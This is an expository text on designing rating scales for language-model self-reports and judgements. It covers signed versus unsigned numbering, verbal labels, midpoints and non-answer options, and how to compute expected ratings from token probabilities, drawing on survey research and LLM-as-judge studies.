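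Signed numbers can lower answers as well as raise them. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed a survey of 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain that included five questions about the effects of climate change. The scale had bipolar labels, from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", and was numbered either −5 to +5 or 0 to 10. When asked about the effect on people in the world, 82% chose a number below the middle on the signed scale, compared with 71% on the 0–10 scale. Averages were lower on the signed scale for all five questions, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

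Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that negative numbers led to harsher judgements of a topic that already worried people. In both surveys, fewer people chose the middle of the signed scale (9% against 20% in the German survey), and answers moved towards the side that most people already favoured. A printed zero may make the border between good and bad easier to notice. But this can't be the full explanation, because Bottoni and Aizpurua also describe an older experiment by O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues (1995), about how entertaining television adverts are compared with the programmes. Its labels were also clearly bipolar, but negative numbers pushed answers towards the top. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the question, so a designer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

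The choice of numbers can affect answers even when none are negative. In a Pew Research experiment that Bottoni and Aizpurua cite, renumbering a left–right political scale from 0–6 to 1–7 led fewer people to choose the middle and moved answers towards the lower end.

The choice of numbers also limits how much information a rating can give. Schwarz and colleagues point out that if most people have had more success than failure, they will use only the positive half of a signed scale. The percentages from the German survey fit this. With undecided respondents excluded, the answers had an entropy of about 2.8 bits on the 0–10 scale and about 2.5 bits on the signed one. A language model that nearly always describes itself as content would probably also use only the positive half of a signed mood scale.

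### Which points get words

Tourangeau and colleagues, as summarised by Bottoni and Aizpurua, proposed that people reading a scale rely on words first, numbers second and purely visual cues last. If so, clear verbal labels should limit the harm from poorly chosen numbers, though this doesn't settle how many points need labels.

Researchers disagree about whether to label every point on a scale, and *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* sets out the arguments on both sides. People find it more natural to give an opinion in words, but they may interpret a phrase such as "somewhat favor" differently. Numbers are more abstract, but they at least make the steps seem equal.

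*A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, finds that most studies favour labelling every point, because people then answer more reliably. A few older studies found the opposite. According to several studies in the review, including one by Weijters and colleagues, full labelling also makes people agree with statements more often and choose the extremes less often. That is a reason not to compare averages from a fully labelled scale with averages from one labelled only at the ends.

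Labels can also distort a scale if the designer misjudges how positive or negative they sound. French-Lazovik and Gibson (1984), in *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, found that the usual labels for rating people's performance are more negative than their users believe, which pushes ratings towards the high end. If "average" sounds like a criticism, few raters will give it to a colleague who is average. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing labels whose distances from one another researchers have measured. *Selecting Response Anchors With Equal Intervals for Summated Rating Scales* reports these distances for common labels of agreement, frequency, amount and quality.

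For people, the main drawback of labelling every point is the effort of reading all the options, which hardly matters for a language model. The ambiguity of unlabelled points matters as much for a model as for a person. But labelling every point is impractical on a long scale, because English has far fewer than 21 distinct phrases to use as labels.

### Describing what each rating means

A label can be a single adjective or a description of what belongs at that level. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who rate search dogs, gives the usual argument for descriptions. Raters differ in what they mean by "good", and descriptions reduce that difference. Raters who know what each level looks like should also be more willing to use the whole scale.

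A description that uses an example can bias the rating towards that example. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people watched recorded lectures and rated them on scales that included examples of good or bad teaching. The examples had occurred in the recordings but did not represent the lecturer's overall performance. The ratings moved towards the examples, and it made no significant difference whether people read the scale before or after watching. People seem to have given too much weight to incidents they recognised from the scale.

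The same could happen with a self-rating. If a prompt defines 8 as "you are enjoying an interesting philosophical discussion" and the conversation is about philosophy, a model may answer 8 because the topic matches.

### Sixteen versions of the same scale

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) is the most thorough test of these choices on language models, and it studies models as judges. The models rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash.

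Each model rated every text on 16 scales, which combined three features:

- Format: the model could use decimals (continuous) or only whole numbers (ordinal).
- Range: the scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- Sign: the numbers were centred on zero, as in −5 to +5, or had no negative values, as in 0 to 10.

The shorter unsigned scales started at 1 and the longer ones at 0, so that each had an exact middle. Jo and colleagues converted every score $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ to a common range of 0 to 1:

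$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one feature. For each pair, they calculated the average distance between a text's two converted scores. They also divided the common range into equal thirds (for toxicity, "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic") and counted the texts whose two scores fell in different thirds.

| Feature changed | Pairs of scales | Average shift in score | Texts that changed category |
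|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 8 | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 24 | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 8 | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Changing any one feature shifted scores by about a tenth of the scale and moved about one text in five into a different category. Changing the sign shifted scores least on average but caused the most category changes, because a small shift is enough to move a score near a boundary across it.

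Rounding accounts for part of this. If a model's scores were spread evenly over a continuous 3-point scale, rounding them to whole numbers would move them by 0.125 on average. The actual shift between the two formats on 3-point scales was 0.146, only slightly more. On 21-point scales, rounding should move scores by 0.0125, but the actual shift was 0.078. The share of texts that changed category stayed between 18.2% and 20.1% at every scale length. Something other than rounding was therefore changing the scores on the longer scales.

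Labels may be part of the explanation. The prompts for continuous scales defined only the low end, the middle and the high end. The prompts for ordinal scales with five or more points also labelled the levels in between, with phrases such as "slightly toxic" and "strongly toxic". Switching from a continuous scale to one of these ordinal scales therefore also added labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of labelling.

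Chance probably contributed too. Jo and colleagues ran the three open models at temperature 1, so a model could give the same text two different scores on the same scale. They do not report how much scores varied when the scale stayed the same. Without that baseline, 0.10 is an upper estimate of the scale's effect.

### Why toxicity ratings moved most

These averages combine tasks with very different results. Depending on which feature changed, 29–40% of comments moved to a different toxicity category. The figures were 13–15% for political leaning and 8–10% for sentiment. The task accounted for 58.9% of the variation in how many texts changed category, and the choice of model for 1.3%. Qwen3.8 27B was the most sensitive of the five models and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the least, but all three features affected the results of every model.

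For toxicity, whether the scale included negative numbers had the largest effect. Models placed between 12% and 22% of comments in the highest third of continuous scales without negative numbers, compared with between 47% and 52% on continuous scales with them. Jo and colleagues infer that the models treated 0 as "not toxic", wherever it was on the scale.

This misreading would inflate the results. Suppose a model judges a comment to be 40% of the way from harmless to as toxic as possible. On a 0–10 scale it answers 4, which converts to 0.4 and falls in the middle third. On a scale from −5 to +5, a model that treats 0 as harmless answers +2, which converts to 0.7 and falls in the highest third. A completely harmless comment would get 0, which converts to 0.5 and counts as "moderately toxic".

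The models may have made this mistake even though the toxicity prompt assigned the lowest score on the scale to texts with no toxicity. The German adults had similarly treated zero as the score for people with neither success nor failure to report. When zero is read this way, the numbers below it have no sensible meaning for a unipolar quality such as toxicity, since a comment can't be less toxic than harmless.

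The sign mattered less when more points had verbal labels. Across the three tasks, changing the sign moved an average of 24.4% of texts into another category on continuous scales, compared with 16.3% on ordinal ones. An ordinal scale from −2 to +2 labels −1 "slightly toxic", which makes it hard to read every negative number as harmless. This fits the proposal that words take precedence over numbers, although the ordinal scales also differed in not allowing decimals.

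Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for unipolar qualities, with the lowest number meaning absence. This is good advice, but toxicity was the only unipolar task they tried, and its scores may have shifted more for reasons unrelated to toxicity being unipolar. Those scores were also the hardest to check. Their rank correlation with human labels was only 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for sentiment, and the toxicity labels record the share of people who found a comment toxic rather than how toxic it was.

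### Why detailed rubrics did not help

Jo and colleagues ran the whole experiment with two kinds of prompt. One only asked for a rating, and the other added a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for giving a score. The rubric split the task into parts, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, and described low, middling and high levels of each. With the rubric, the model scored each part and then gave an overall score.

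The rubric made almost no difference to how much scores depended on the scale. For each of the three features, the results with and without it were within 0.007 of each other. Jo and colleagues had used the rubric to test why scores shifted. Clear criteria should have reduced the shifts if the models had only a vague idea of what to look for, but not if they had difficulty turning a judgement into a number. The result favours the second explanation.

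The rubric described what evidence to look for at three broad levels, but not how a 7 differs from an 8. A prompt that described every number might do better. The experiment did not include one, so it does not show that describing scores is useless.

The result seems to conflict with several studies that Jo and colleagues cite, including Hashemi and colleagues' *LLM-Rubric* (2024), in which rubrics made models' scores more consistent. But a rubric can make a model more consistent on one scale without making its scores match across two different scales. The accuracy results also give rubrics little support. For political leaning, agreement with the human labels was lower with the rubric for every model and every scale, averaging 0.51 with it and 0.56 without it, where 1 is perfect. However, those labels describe the news outlet rather than the sentence, so a model could read a sentence correctly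 and still disagree with its label. For sentiment and toxicity, the rubric changed the average correlation with human labels by less than 0.01.

Letting the models reason for longer helped only slightly. Jo and colleagues had run all five models at their lowest reasoning setting, so they repeated the experiment with the three open models at higher settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, the average shift fell by 0.009 for changes of format, 0.006 for range and 0.016 for sign. The share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for sign and 1.1 for format, and did not change clearly for range. For Qwen3.8 27B, extra reasoning raised that share from 19.1% to 22.0% when the range changed.

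No scale agreed best with people on every task. Three-point whole-number scales had the lowest correlations for sentiment, at 0.87 to 0.90, but the best agreement among whole-number scales for political leaning, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.48 for 21 points. Jo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check their main findings on at least one other scale.

### What remains untested for self-ratings

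No experiment appears to have compared how different labels affect a model's ratings of its own mood. Dai and Wang did not label the points between the ends of their confidence scales, and Anthropic's welfare interviews used one set of labels throughout.

The tendency to read 0 as "none" should carry over to self-ratings, because it depends on what the number means, not on what the model is rating. The effect of labels is harder to predict. If a model learned in training to call itself "content", it may choose whichever point has that label. Labelling every point would then make the ratings more stable but less informative.

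Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking for the same self-rating in separate copies of many conversations, labelling only the ends of the scale in some copies and every point in others. They could then move the word "content" up or down by one point. If the ratings moved with the word, the model would be choosing the word rather than the level. Comparing the ratings with a probe's readings would show which set of labels produces ratings that follow the internal state more closely. Average ratings can't show this, because a higher average isn't necessarily more accurate.

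### Rewriting a poor question

"Rate your wellbeing, −5 to 5" has several faults. "Wellbeing" can cover anything from a passing mood to a sense of purpose. The question does not specify a period or label −5, 0 or 5. The negative numbers suggest two opposites, but the question names only one. For a negative rating, a model also usually has to produce a minus sign before the digit, so the scale loses the convenience of single-digit ratings.

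A designer who wants to know whether the model's state is good or bad on balance needs a bipolar question:

> How negative or positive is your mood right now, from 1 (very negative) through 4 (neither negative nor positive) to 7 (very positive)?

"How negative or positive" mentions both poles, so the low end can't be mistaken for an absence of good feeling. "Mood" is narrower than "wellbeing" and leaves out matters such as purpose and autonomy. "Right now" limits the answer to this moment in the conversation, so a researcher can compare it with a probe reading taken at the same point. Both end labels use "very" so that they sound equally far from the middle. The label on 4 marks the neutral point, although whether to include one is a separate decision.

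Schwarz and colleagues would recommend −3 to +3 here, because signed numbers make it obvious that the scale has two sides. The numbers matter less when words label both poles and the middle, since the labels already show this. Jo and colleagues' bipolar tasks were also much less sensitive to the scale than toxicity was. The single digits from 1 to 7 are therefore a reasonable choice whenever the program reads probabilities. If it reads only the text of the answer, −3 to +3 is worth including in a pilot.

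A designer who wants to know how much of one particular feeling is present needs a unipolar question:

> How much enjoyment do you feel right now, from 0 (no enjoyment) to 9 (very strong enjoyment)?

The question uses "how much" to ask for an amount of a single feeling, enjoyment. "No enjoyment" describes the absence of that feeling, whereas "not enjoying it" could also mean disliking it. Zero naturally stands for nothing, and it is also the lowest number on this scale, so the misreading that probably inflated the toxicity scores can't occur. "Very strong" suits a feeling better than a word such as "good" because it describes the feeling's intensity rather than judging it. The points in between are unlabelled because it would be hard to find eight distinct, evenly spaced phrases.

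The unipolar form needs a second question about distress if the researcher also cares about bad states. Asking both questions distinguishes a model that reports strong enjoyment and strong distress from one that reports neither, while the bipolar scale would give both models the same score. A model may answer 0 to every question about distress, but a pilot would reveal this quickly. Both questions also assume, as the original did, that the model has a mood or feelings to rate, and no choice of numbers or labels can remove that assumption.

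## Deciding whether to offer a midpoint

Only a scale with an odd number of points has a midpoint. Whether to include one hardly matters on a unipolar question, because the middle of a scale from "no enjoyment" to "very strong enjoyment" means moderate enjoyment. On a bipolar question, or when a model has to compare two things, the midpoint is the only rating that doesn't take a side, and raters may choose it for very different reasons.

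### What a middle answer can mean

Suppose a model answers 4 when asked how negative or positive its mood is, from 1 to 7. The answer could mean any of these:

- Moderate level: its mood is halfway between the two poles.
- Balanced reasons: something in the conversation is pleasant, something else is unpleasant, and the two cancel out.
- No opinion: the model has nothing on which to base a rating.
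- Refusal to say: training has taught the model not to take a position on such questions.
- Not applicable: the model has no moods, so neither word fits.

Only a moderate level is clearly a position on the scale. A 4 can also represent balanced reasons, but it then hides strong feelings on both sides. The last three meanings are not levels of mood, and counting them as 4s pulls the average towards the middle.

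Using the midpoint to mean "I can't tell" can change which of two models has the higher average. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged 4.41 in Anthropic's welfare interviews, where 4 was neutral. If 40% of its answers had been 4s that meant "I can't tell", the rest would have averaged 4.68, slightly above Claude Opus 5's average of 4.66. Which model ranked higher would then depend on how often each used 4 in this way.

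### Why people choose the middle

In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) studied what people mean when they choose a midpoint. Interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweighed the dangers. Each question had five options, with a "neither/nor" in the middle. The interviewers then asked everyone who chose the middle option whether they had an opinion that was right in the middle or no real opinion.

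Only 18% of the middle answers about the Commission, 13% of those about nanotechnology and 26% of those about modified food were neutral opinions. Depending on the topic, between 69% and 84% really meant "don't know", and the rest were unclear.

Listing "don't know" among the options did not solve the problem. In a second survey, 1,049 people answered the question about the Commission, and about half of them saw "don't know" on the card. Listing it raised the share of "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%, but the share of middle answers barely changed (24.7% without the option and 23.9% with it).

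Sturgis and his colleagues think people choose the midpoint to avoid admitting ignorance. Among those who chose it on a question about the Commission when they meant "don't know", 45% were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who said "don't know". Embarrassment probably doesn't explain a language model's midpoint answers, but training that rewards balanced-sounding answers could have the same effect.

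The survey deliberately used obscure topics, so the share of hidden "don't knows" would probably be lower for familiar ones, though a model's own mood may be more like an obscure topic. The follow-up question was also a self-report, and the survey did not check the answers against an independent measure.

Rasch analysis, a statistical method for testing rating scales, provides less direct evidence. It places people and answer options on a single line and estimates a threshold $\delta_k$ for each option $k$, which is the level at which options $k-1$ and $k$ are equally likely:

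$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = e^{\theta - \delta_k}$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's level of whatever the scale measures. The thresholds should rise from one option to the next. If the threshold for option 4 is below the threshold for option 3, then 3 is never the most likely answer, whatever the value of $\theta$, so it does not work as a step between 2 and 4.

In *Rasch Analysis of the Arabic Fear-Avoidance Beliefs Questionnaire*, Aldaihan, Alsubiheen and Alnahdi (2026) applied this method to answers from 113 people with low back pain. The patients rated statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), with 3 labelled "unsure". The thresholds were out of order for all 11 scored statements. Treating "unsure" as a missing answer and merging some neighbouring options corrected the order for six statements but not the other five, so "unsure" was not the only fault. The lack of labels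 on 1, 2, 4 and 5 may be another.

A midpoint can also be in the right order among the options and still add little. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Schutte, Wissing and colleagues, 2016) studied 601 adults who used a 7-point scale with "can't say true or false" in the middle. For statements about having found meaning in life, this was the most likely answer over a range of only 0.36 units on the Rasch scale, below the usual guideline of at least 1.4. The options just below it covered similarly narrow ranges, so people barely distinguished "can't say" from mild disagreement.

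### When models can answer "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made language models choose between pairs of outcomes and concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, using every pair of 11 countries in both orders and repeating each question three times at temperature 1.

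On a 5-point scale where 3 meant "no preference", GPT-4o answered 3 every time, so every country scored 0.50 on a range from 0 to 1. On a 4-point scale with the same labels but no neutral option, some countries scored higher than others.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely creates such preferences. Their experiment does show that any report of the ranking should mention the forced choice. But GPT-4o's neutral answers have an entropy of zero, meaning it answered 3 every time. These answers can't show that it values lives equally, because a model trained never to rank human lives would give the same answers as a model with no preference.

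A preference for the digit 3 may also have contributed to the neutral answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, instruction-tuned models chose 3 most often when picking between 1 and 5 in 30 of 33 conditions. Giving "no preference" a different number would show how much of the neutrality comes from the digit.

The ranking on the 4-point scale should be compared with what chance would produce, because 11 averages will almost never be exactly equal. If GPT-4o had picked at random between the two mild options, which convert to 1/3 and 2/3, each country's average of 60 ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The gap between the highest and lowest of the 11 averages would then average about 0.07. Only a clearly wider gap, or the same order in a new set of answers, would suggest that the ranking isn't just chance.

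Adding or removing a midpoint doesn't always have such a large effect. Khan and colleagues also had five models rate job applicants' cover letters on scales of four, five and six points. The letters had been rewritten to express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The average ratings differed significantly between scales for five of the six cultural dimensions. But the standard deviation of the three averages was only 0.03 to 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1. Some labels had also changed along with the number of points.

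In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested neutral options on 24 models. They asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, it prioritised, and let it answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which different values favoured different actions. They then ranked the same 16 values by each model's stated preferences and again by its choices in the dilemmas, excluding neutral answers from both rankings.

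Mahajan and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their choices, with and without the option of a neutral answer. When models could answer neutrally about their stated preferences, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. With no neutral option in either part, the rank correlation between stated preferences and choices varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers only for stated preferences raised the correlation for most models, and it reached about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When both parts allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

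The correlation may have fallen because neutral answers left too few comparisons to rank the values, rather than because the models' choices had become less consistent with their values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model answers neutrally to 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, and it takes at least 15 to link 16 values into one ranking. The dilemmas also provide too few comparisons when a model rarely commits to an action. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this case.

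### The case for and against forcing a choice

A designer who wants to predict a model's choices has good reason to leave out the midpoint, because a neutral answer can hide a preference that affects those choices. Training may teach a model to answer "no preference" when asked about a sensitive topic without removing the preference. Many real tasks, such as ranking job applications, also have no neutral option.

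Some evidence suggests that forced answers contain real preferences. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias in models, letting models skip the question rarely changed their preferences by more than five percentage points. When they did answer, they favoured much the same options as when they were forced to choose. Mahajan and colleagues' results also support this view, because the models' stated preferences predicted their forced choices well.

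However, without a midpoint, a rater who has no preference must still pick a side, and that choice then looks like a preference. The choice may not be random. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies on removing the neutral option. Without it, people favoured whichever option was better on the more important attribute, and they became more averse to risk. Judgements of options with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks changed more than judgements of options that were average in every respect. Removing the midpoint can therefore shift the average rating in one direction, and asking more people won't correct it.

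Sturgis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues (2009), who asked people who chose the midpoint which way they leaned. Grouping those who leaned one way with people who had taken a mild position from the start made the ratings less valid. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that the people who chose the midpoint belonged there. This fits the result for Llama 3.1 405B, whose stated preferences predicted its choices better once it could leave out comparisons on which it had no firm view.

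Both sides can be right about the same set of answers. A model may have a weak preference in some comparisons and none in others, and a forced choice records both the same way.

### Telling a weak preference from a manufactured one

The cheapest check is to swap the order of the options. Suppose a model picks A in 80% of runs when A comes first, but in only 30% when A comes second. Most of this is a habit of picking the first option, but a weak preference may remain. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of runs in which the model picks A in first and second position, and position always adds the same amount to the log-odds, the preference for A is

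$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right)$$

In the example, $d$ is 0.27, so the model would pick A about 57% of the time if position had no effect. It takes about 150 sampled answers in each order to distinguish a preference this weak from none. A program that can read the answer distribution needs only one answer in each order.

Wording and format need the same treatment. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 survey questions, each with four options and no midpoint. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of the chosen option instead of its number, often moved the average rating on a range from 0 to 1 by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. A preference that disappears when the designer rewords the question is probably a product of the wording.

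The choices should also be transitive, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Pairwise choices among three options can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. Eleven countries form 165 triples, about 41 of which would be cycles by chance. Far fewer cycles would show that the model follows a consistent order, but that order might not reflect preference. It could, for example, match how often each country's name occurs in the training text.

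For that reason, the forced ratings should also predict a criterion, such as which task the model picks when each has a different drawback. A rating of "slightly prefer A" is informative if the model later chooses A more often after giving it than after giving "slightly prefer B". The criterion must not use the same wording and options as the rating, or the same response habit could make the two agree.

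It also helps to test the format where no preference exists. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a design in which a model answers on behalf of an invented user, whom the prompt might describe as indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. In separate runs with the same alternatives, the model reports the user's stated preference, makes a forced choice, or chooses with an "indifferent" option available. If forced choices lean towards one finish even though the model correctly reports indifference, the lean comes from the format or from the model's own habits. A designer can then check the self-ratings for the same lean.

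### Giving non-answers their own place

A midpoint and an option not to answer serve different purposes. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) separated the two by letting models respond freely to 105 political statements. A judge model then sorted the responses into four levels of agreement, with no midpoint, and a separate "prefer not to answer" category. That category contained 92.55% of the responses from ChatGPT 3.5 and 55.02% of those from Llama 3.2 1B. Wachter and colleagues first analysed whether a model took a position, and then which way the remaining responses leaned. On a 5-point scale, the same avoidance could have been mistaken for moderate political views.

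Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, describe both views. The option may relieve people without an opinion of the pressure to invent one, or it may tempt people who have an opinion to skip the work of giving it. The British survey partly supports the second view, because the extra "don't know" answers about the Commission came from people who would otherwise have taken a side.

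Models overuse such an option only on some kinds of questions. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models had to find an option that met a set of requirements, or answer "none of the above". They never chose "none of the above" when a solution existed. When none existed, three of them chose it in 56–61% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 3%. However, these problems had correct answers, unlike the value comparisons that produced so many neutral answers.

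| Format | What it can record | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Odd scale | a neutral position | non-answers end up in the middle |
| Even scale | which way the model leans | it creates a lean where there is none |
| Even scale with a separate non-answer | a lean, or no rating | a truly neutral model has no suitable answer |
| Odd scale with a separate non-answer | a neutral position, or no rating | cautious models may never take a side |

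For a bipolar mood question, the best default is an odd scale with a separate non-answer option, because a neutral mood is possible. For preferences, it helps to use the same format and then repeat the question on an even scale in a separate copy of the conversation. The odd scale shows how often the model reports a preference when it could pick the midpoint, and the even scale shows which side it picks when it has to choose. An even scale with a non-answer option makes sense when exact neutrality is unlikely or of no interest.

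The 0–9 scale has no middle integer, because its midpoint is 4.5. This isn't a problem for a unipolar question, but on a bipolar one, a neutral model has to answer 4 or 5, and a tiny change in probability can move its greedy rating from negative to positive. The expected rating can still be 4.5, for example when 4 and 5 are equally likely, but an even split between 0 and 9 has the same average.

The program that reads the ratings must also keep the non-answers. Martorell's program, which kept only the digits, would silently delete a "cannot say". The models almost always answered with a digit, but the prompt had asked for nothing else, so this doesn't show that they would have given a rating if they could have declined. If $p_{\text{none}}$ is the total probability of all non-answers, the designer should report it alongside the expected rating among the remaining answers:

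$$E[r \mid \text{rated}] = \frac{\sum_i i\,p(i)}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}$$

For example, a model might put 60% of its probability on a non-answer, 30% on 4 and 10% on 5. Its expected rating is 4.25, but this is calculated from only the 40% of the probability that falls on numeric answers.

The label of the midpoint matters too. Sturgis and colleagues recommend keeping a midpoint but doubt that "neither/nor" is the right label, because it is also true of someone with no opinion. The mood question in the previous section has this fault, since a model without any mood could truthfully answer "neither negative nor positive". A better version would be:

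> How negative or positive is your mood right now, from 1 (very negative) through 4 (neutral mood) to 7 (very positive)? Answer X if you cannot tell, or Z if the question does not apply to you.

"Neutral mood" describes a state, so it doesn't fit a model with no mood to report. The two letters distinguish a model that can't tell what its mood is from one to which the question doesn't apply, and each is easy to read as a single character. People kept hiding "don't know" answers in the midpoint even when they had another option, so a designer should also ask what a sample of the 4s meant, using separate copies of the conversation. The explanation would also be a self-report, but if it changes with the wording of the question, the 4s should not count as evidence of a neutral mood.

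## Reading the answer: most probable, sampled or probability-weighted

Greedy, sampled and expected ratings can lead to different conclusions about the same answers, and some commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities needed to calculate an expected rating. Most of the evidence on which of the three works best comes from judge models, and it generally favours the expected rating.

### From token probabilities to an expected rating

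The expected rating goes back to G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading texts with a language model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge model first writes the grading steps, and a program then averages the scores from 1 to 5, weighting each by its probability.

The weights come from the same two steps as in Martorell's program, adding up the tokens for each number and then rescaling. If $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at the position of the rating, and $V_i$ is the set of tokens that stand for rating $i$, then

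$$p(i) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_i} q(v)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{v \in V_j} q(v)}, \qquad E[r] = \sum_i i\,p(i)$$

Suppose a model gives 45% probability to "7", 12% to "7" with a space before it, 30% to "8", 8% to "8" with a space before it, and 5% to words such as "I". The two forms of 7 total 57% and the two forms of 8 total 38%. Dividing both by their sum of 95% gives 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 8, so the expected rating is 7.4. Without the division it would be 7.03, and a model more likely to begin with "I" would seem to give lower ratings.

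*Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies the same calculation to yes-or-no verdicts. With an open model, the program doesn't have to generate an answer. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) takes the model's scores for the valid rating tokens at the end of the prompt and converts them into a distribution.

### Two answers with the same greedy rating

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 8 in one conversation, and 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 6 in another. Greedy decoding gives a rating of 7 both times, while the expected ratings are 7.4 and 6.6, which preserves a difference of 0.8 between the conversations.

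Sampling can recover the difference without access to the probabilities. A single draw isn't enough, because both conversations will produce a 7 in 36% of cases. But the designer can ask the question 20 times in separate copies of each conversation and average the answers. A single sampled rating has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.49$ in either conversation, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

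$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{20} + \frac{0.24}{20}} \approx 0.15$$

The true difference is about five times as large, so 20 samples per conversation will almost always reveal it.

### What the average hides

An average can also look the same for two very different distributions of answers. On a 0–10 scale, a model that puts all its probability on 5 has an expected rating of 5. So does a model that puts half on 0 and half on 10, although it would never answer 5. If the question is about mood, the first model always reports a middling mood, while the second reports one extreme or the other.

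The standard deviation of the answer distribution tells them apart:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i p(i)\,(i - E[r])^2}$$

It is 0 for the first model and 5 for the second. A designer who reports expected ratings should report it too, and look at the full distribution when it is large.

A split between neighbouring numbers is less of a problem, because it may be how a model expresses a level between them. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) applies this idea to judge models, representing a true score of 3.7 as a 30% chance of 3 and a 70% chance of 4. But a model that is uncertain whether the score is 3 or 4 would produce the same probabilities, so the split alone can't distinguish an intermediate score from uncertainty.

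### Which error each summary minimises

Decision theory offers a way to choose between the mode (the most probable rating), the median and the mean. Suppose the right rating is unknown, the answer distribution gives the probability of each candidate, and we have to summarize the distribution with one number $a$. The best choice of $a$ depends on how bad each kind of error is.

If every wrong answer is equally bad, the expected cost is the chance of a mismatch, $1 - p(a)$. The mode minimises it. If the cost grows with the distance from the right rating, the median is best. Moving $a$ up a little brings it closer to every rating above it and further from every rating below it, which pays off for as long as more than half of the probability lies above. If the cost grows with the square of the distance, then

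$$E[(r-a)^2] = \text{Var}(r) + (E[r]-a)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on $a$, so the cost is lowest when $a$ equals the mean.

For example, a model might put 0.4 on 9, 0.3 on 6 and 0.3 on 5.

| Number reported | Chance of a mismatch | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (mode) | 0.60 | 2.10 | 7.50 |
| 6 (median) | 0.70 | 1.50 | 3.90 |
| 6.9 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.68 | 3.09 |

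The mode is a poor choice here if near misses matter, because most of the probability lies three or four points below it. The mean is never exactly right, but it avoids large errors. The mean also requires treating the points as evenly spaced, which the median does not require.

This argument assumes that the probabilities express uncertainty about a correct rating, which is reasonable for a grade or a confidence rating. A mood rating may have no correct answer for the model to be unsure about, and the reason to use the mean is then more practical. The mean changes whenever probability shifts from one number to another, whereas the mode changes only when a different number becomes the most probable, and the median only when the halfway point of the cumulative probability moves to a different number. Small changes in a model's state are therefore easier to detect in the mean, if they affect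 the answer distribution at all.

### Why the mean beat the mode in judge models

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two on GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, the last of which was trained as a judge). The models judged pairs of answers to the same request, and a human label showed which answer was better. RewardBench supplied 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, and MT-Bench supplied 1,132 pairs on which all human judges agreed.

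In the simplest format, the model rated each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher rating won. In two other formats, it saw both answers together and either rated both or named the better one. The model scored one point for a correct winner and half a point for a tie. Across all combinations of model, format, prompt and benchmark subset, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

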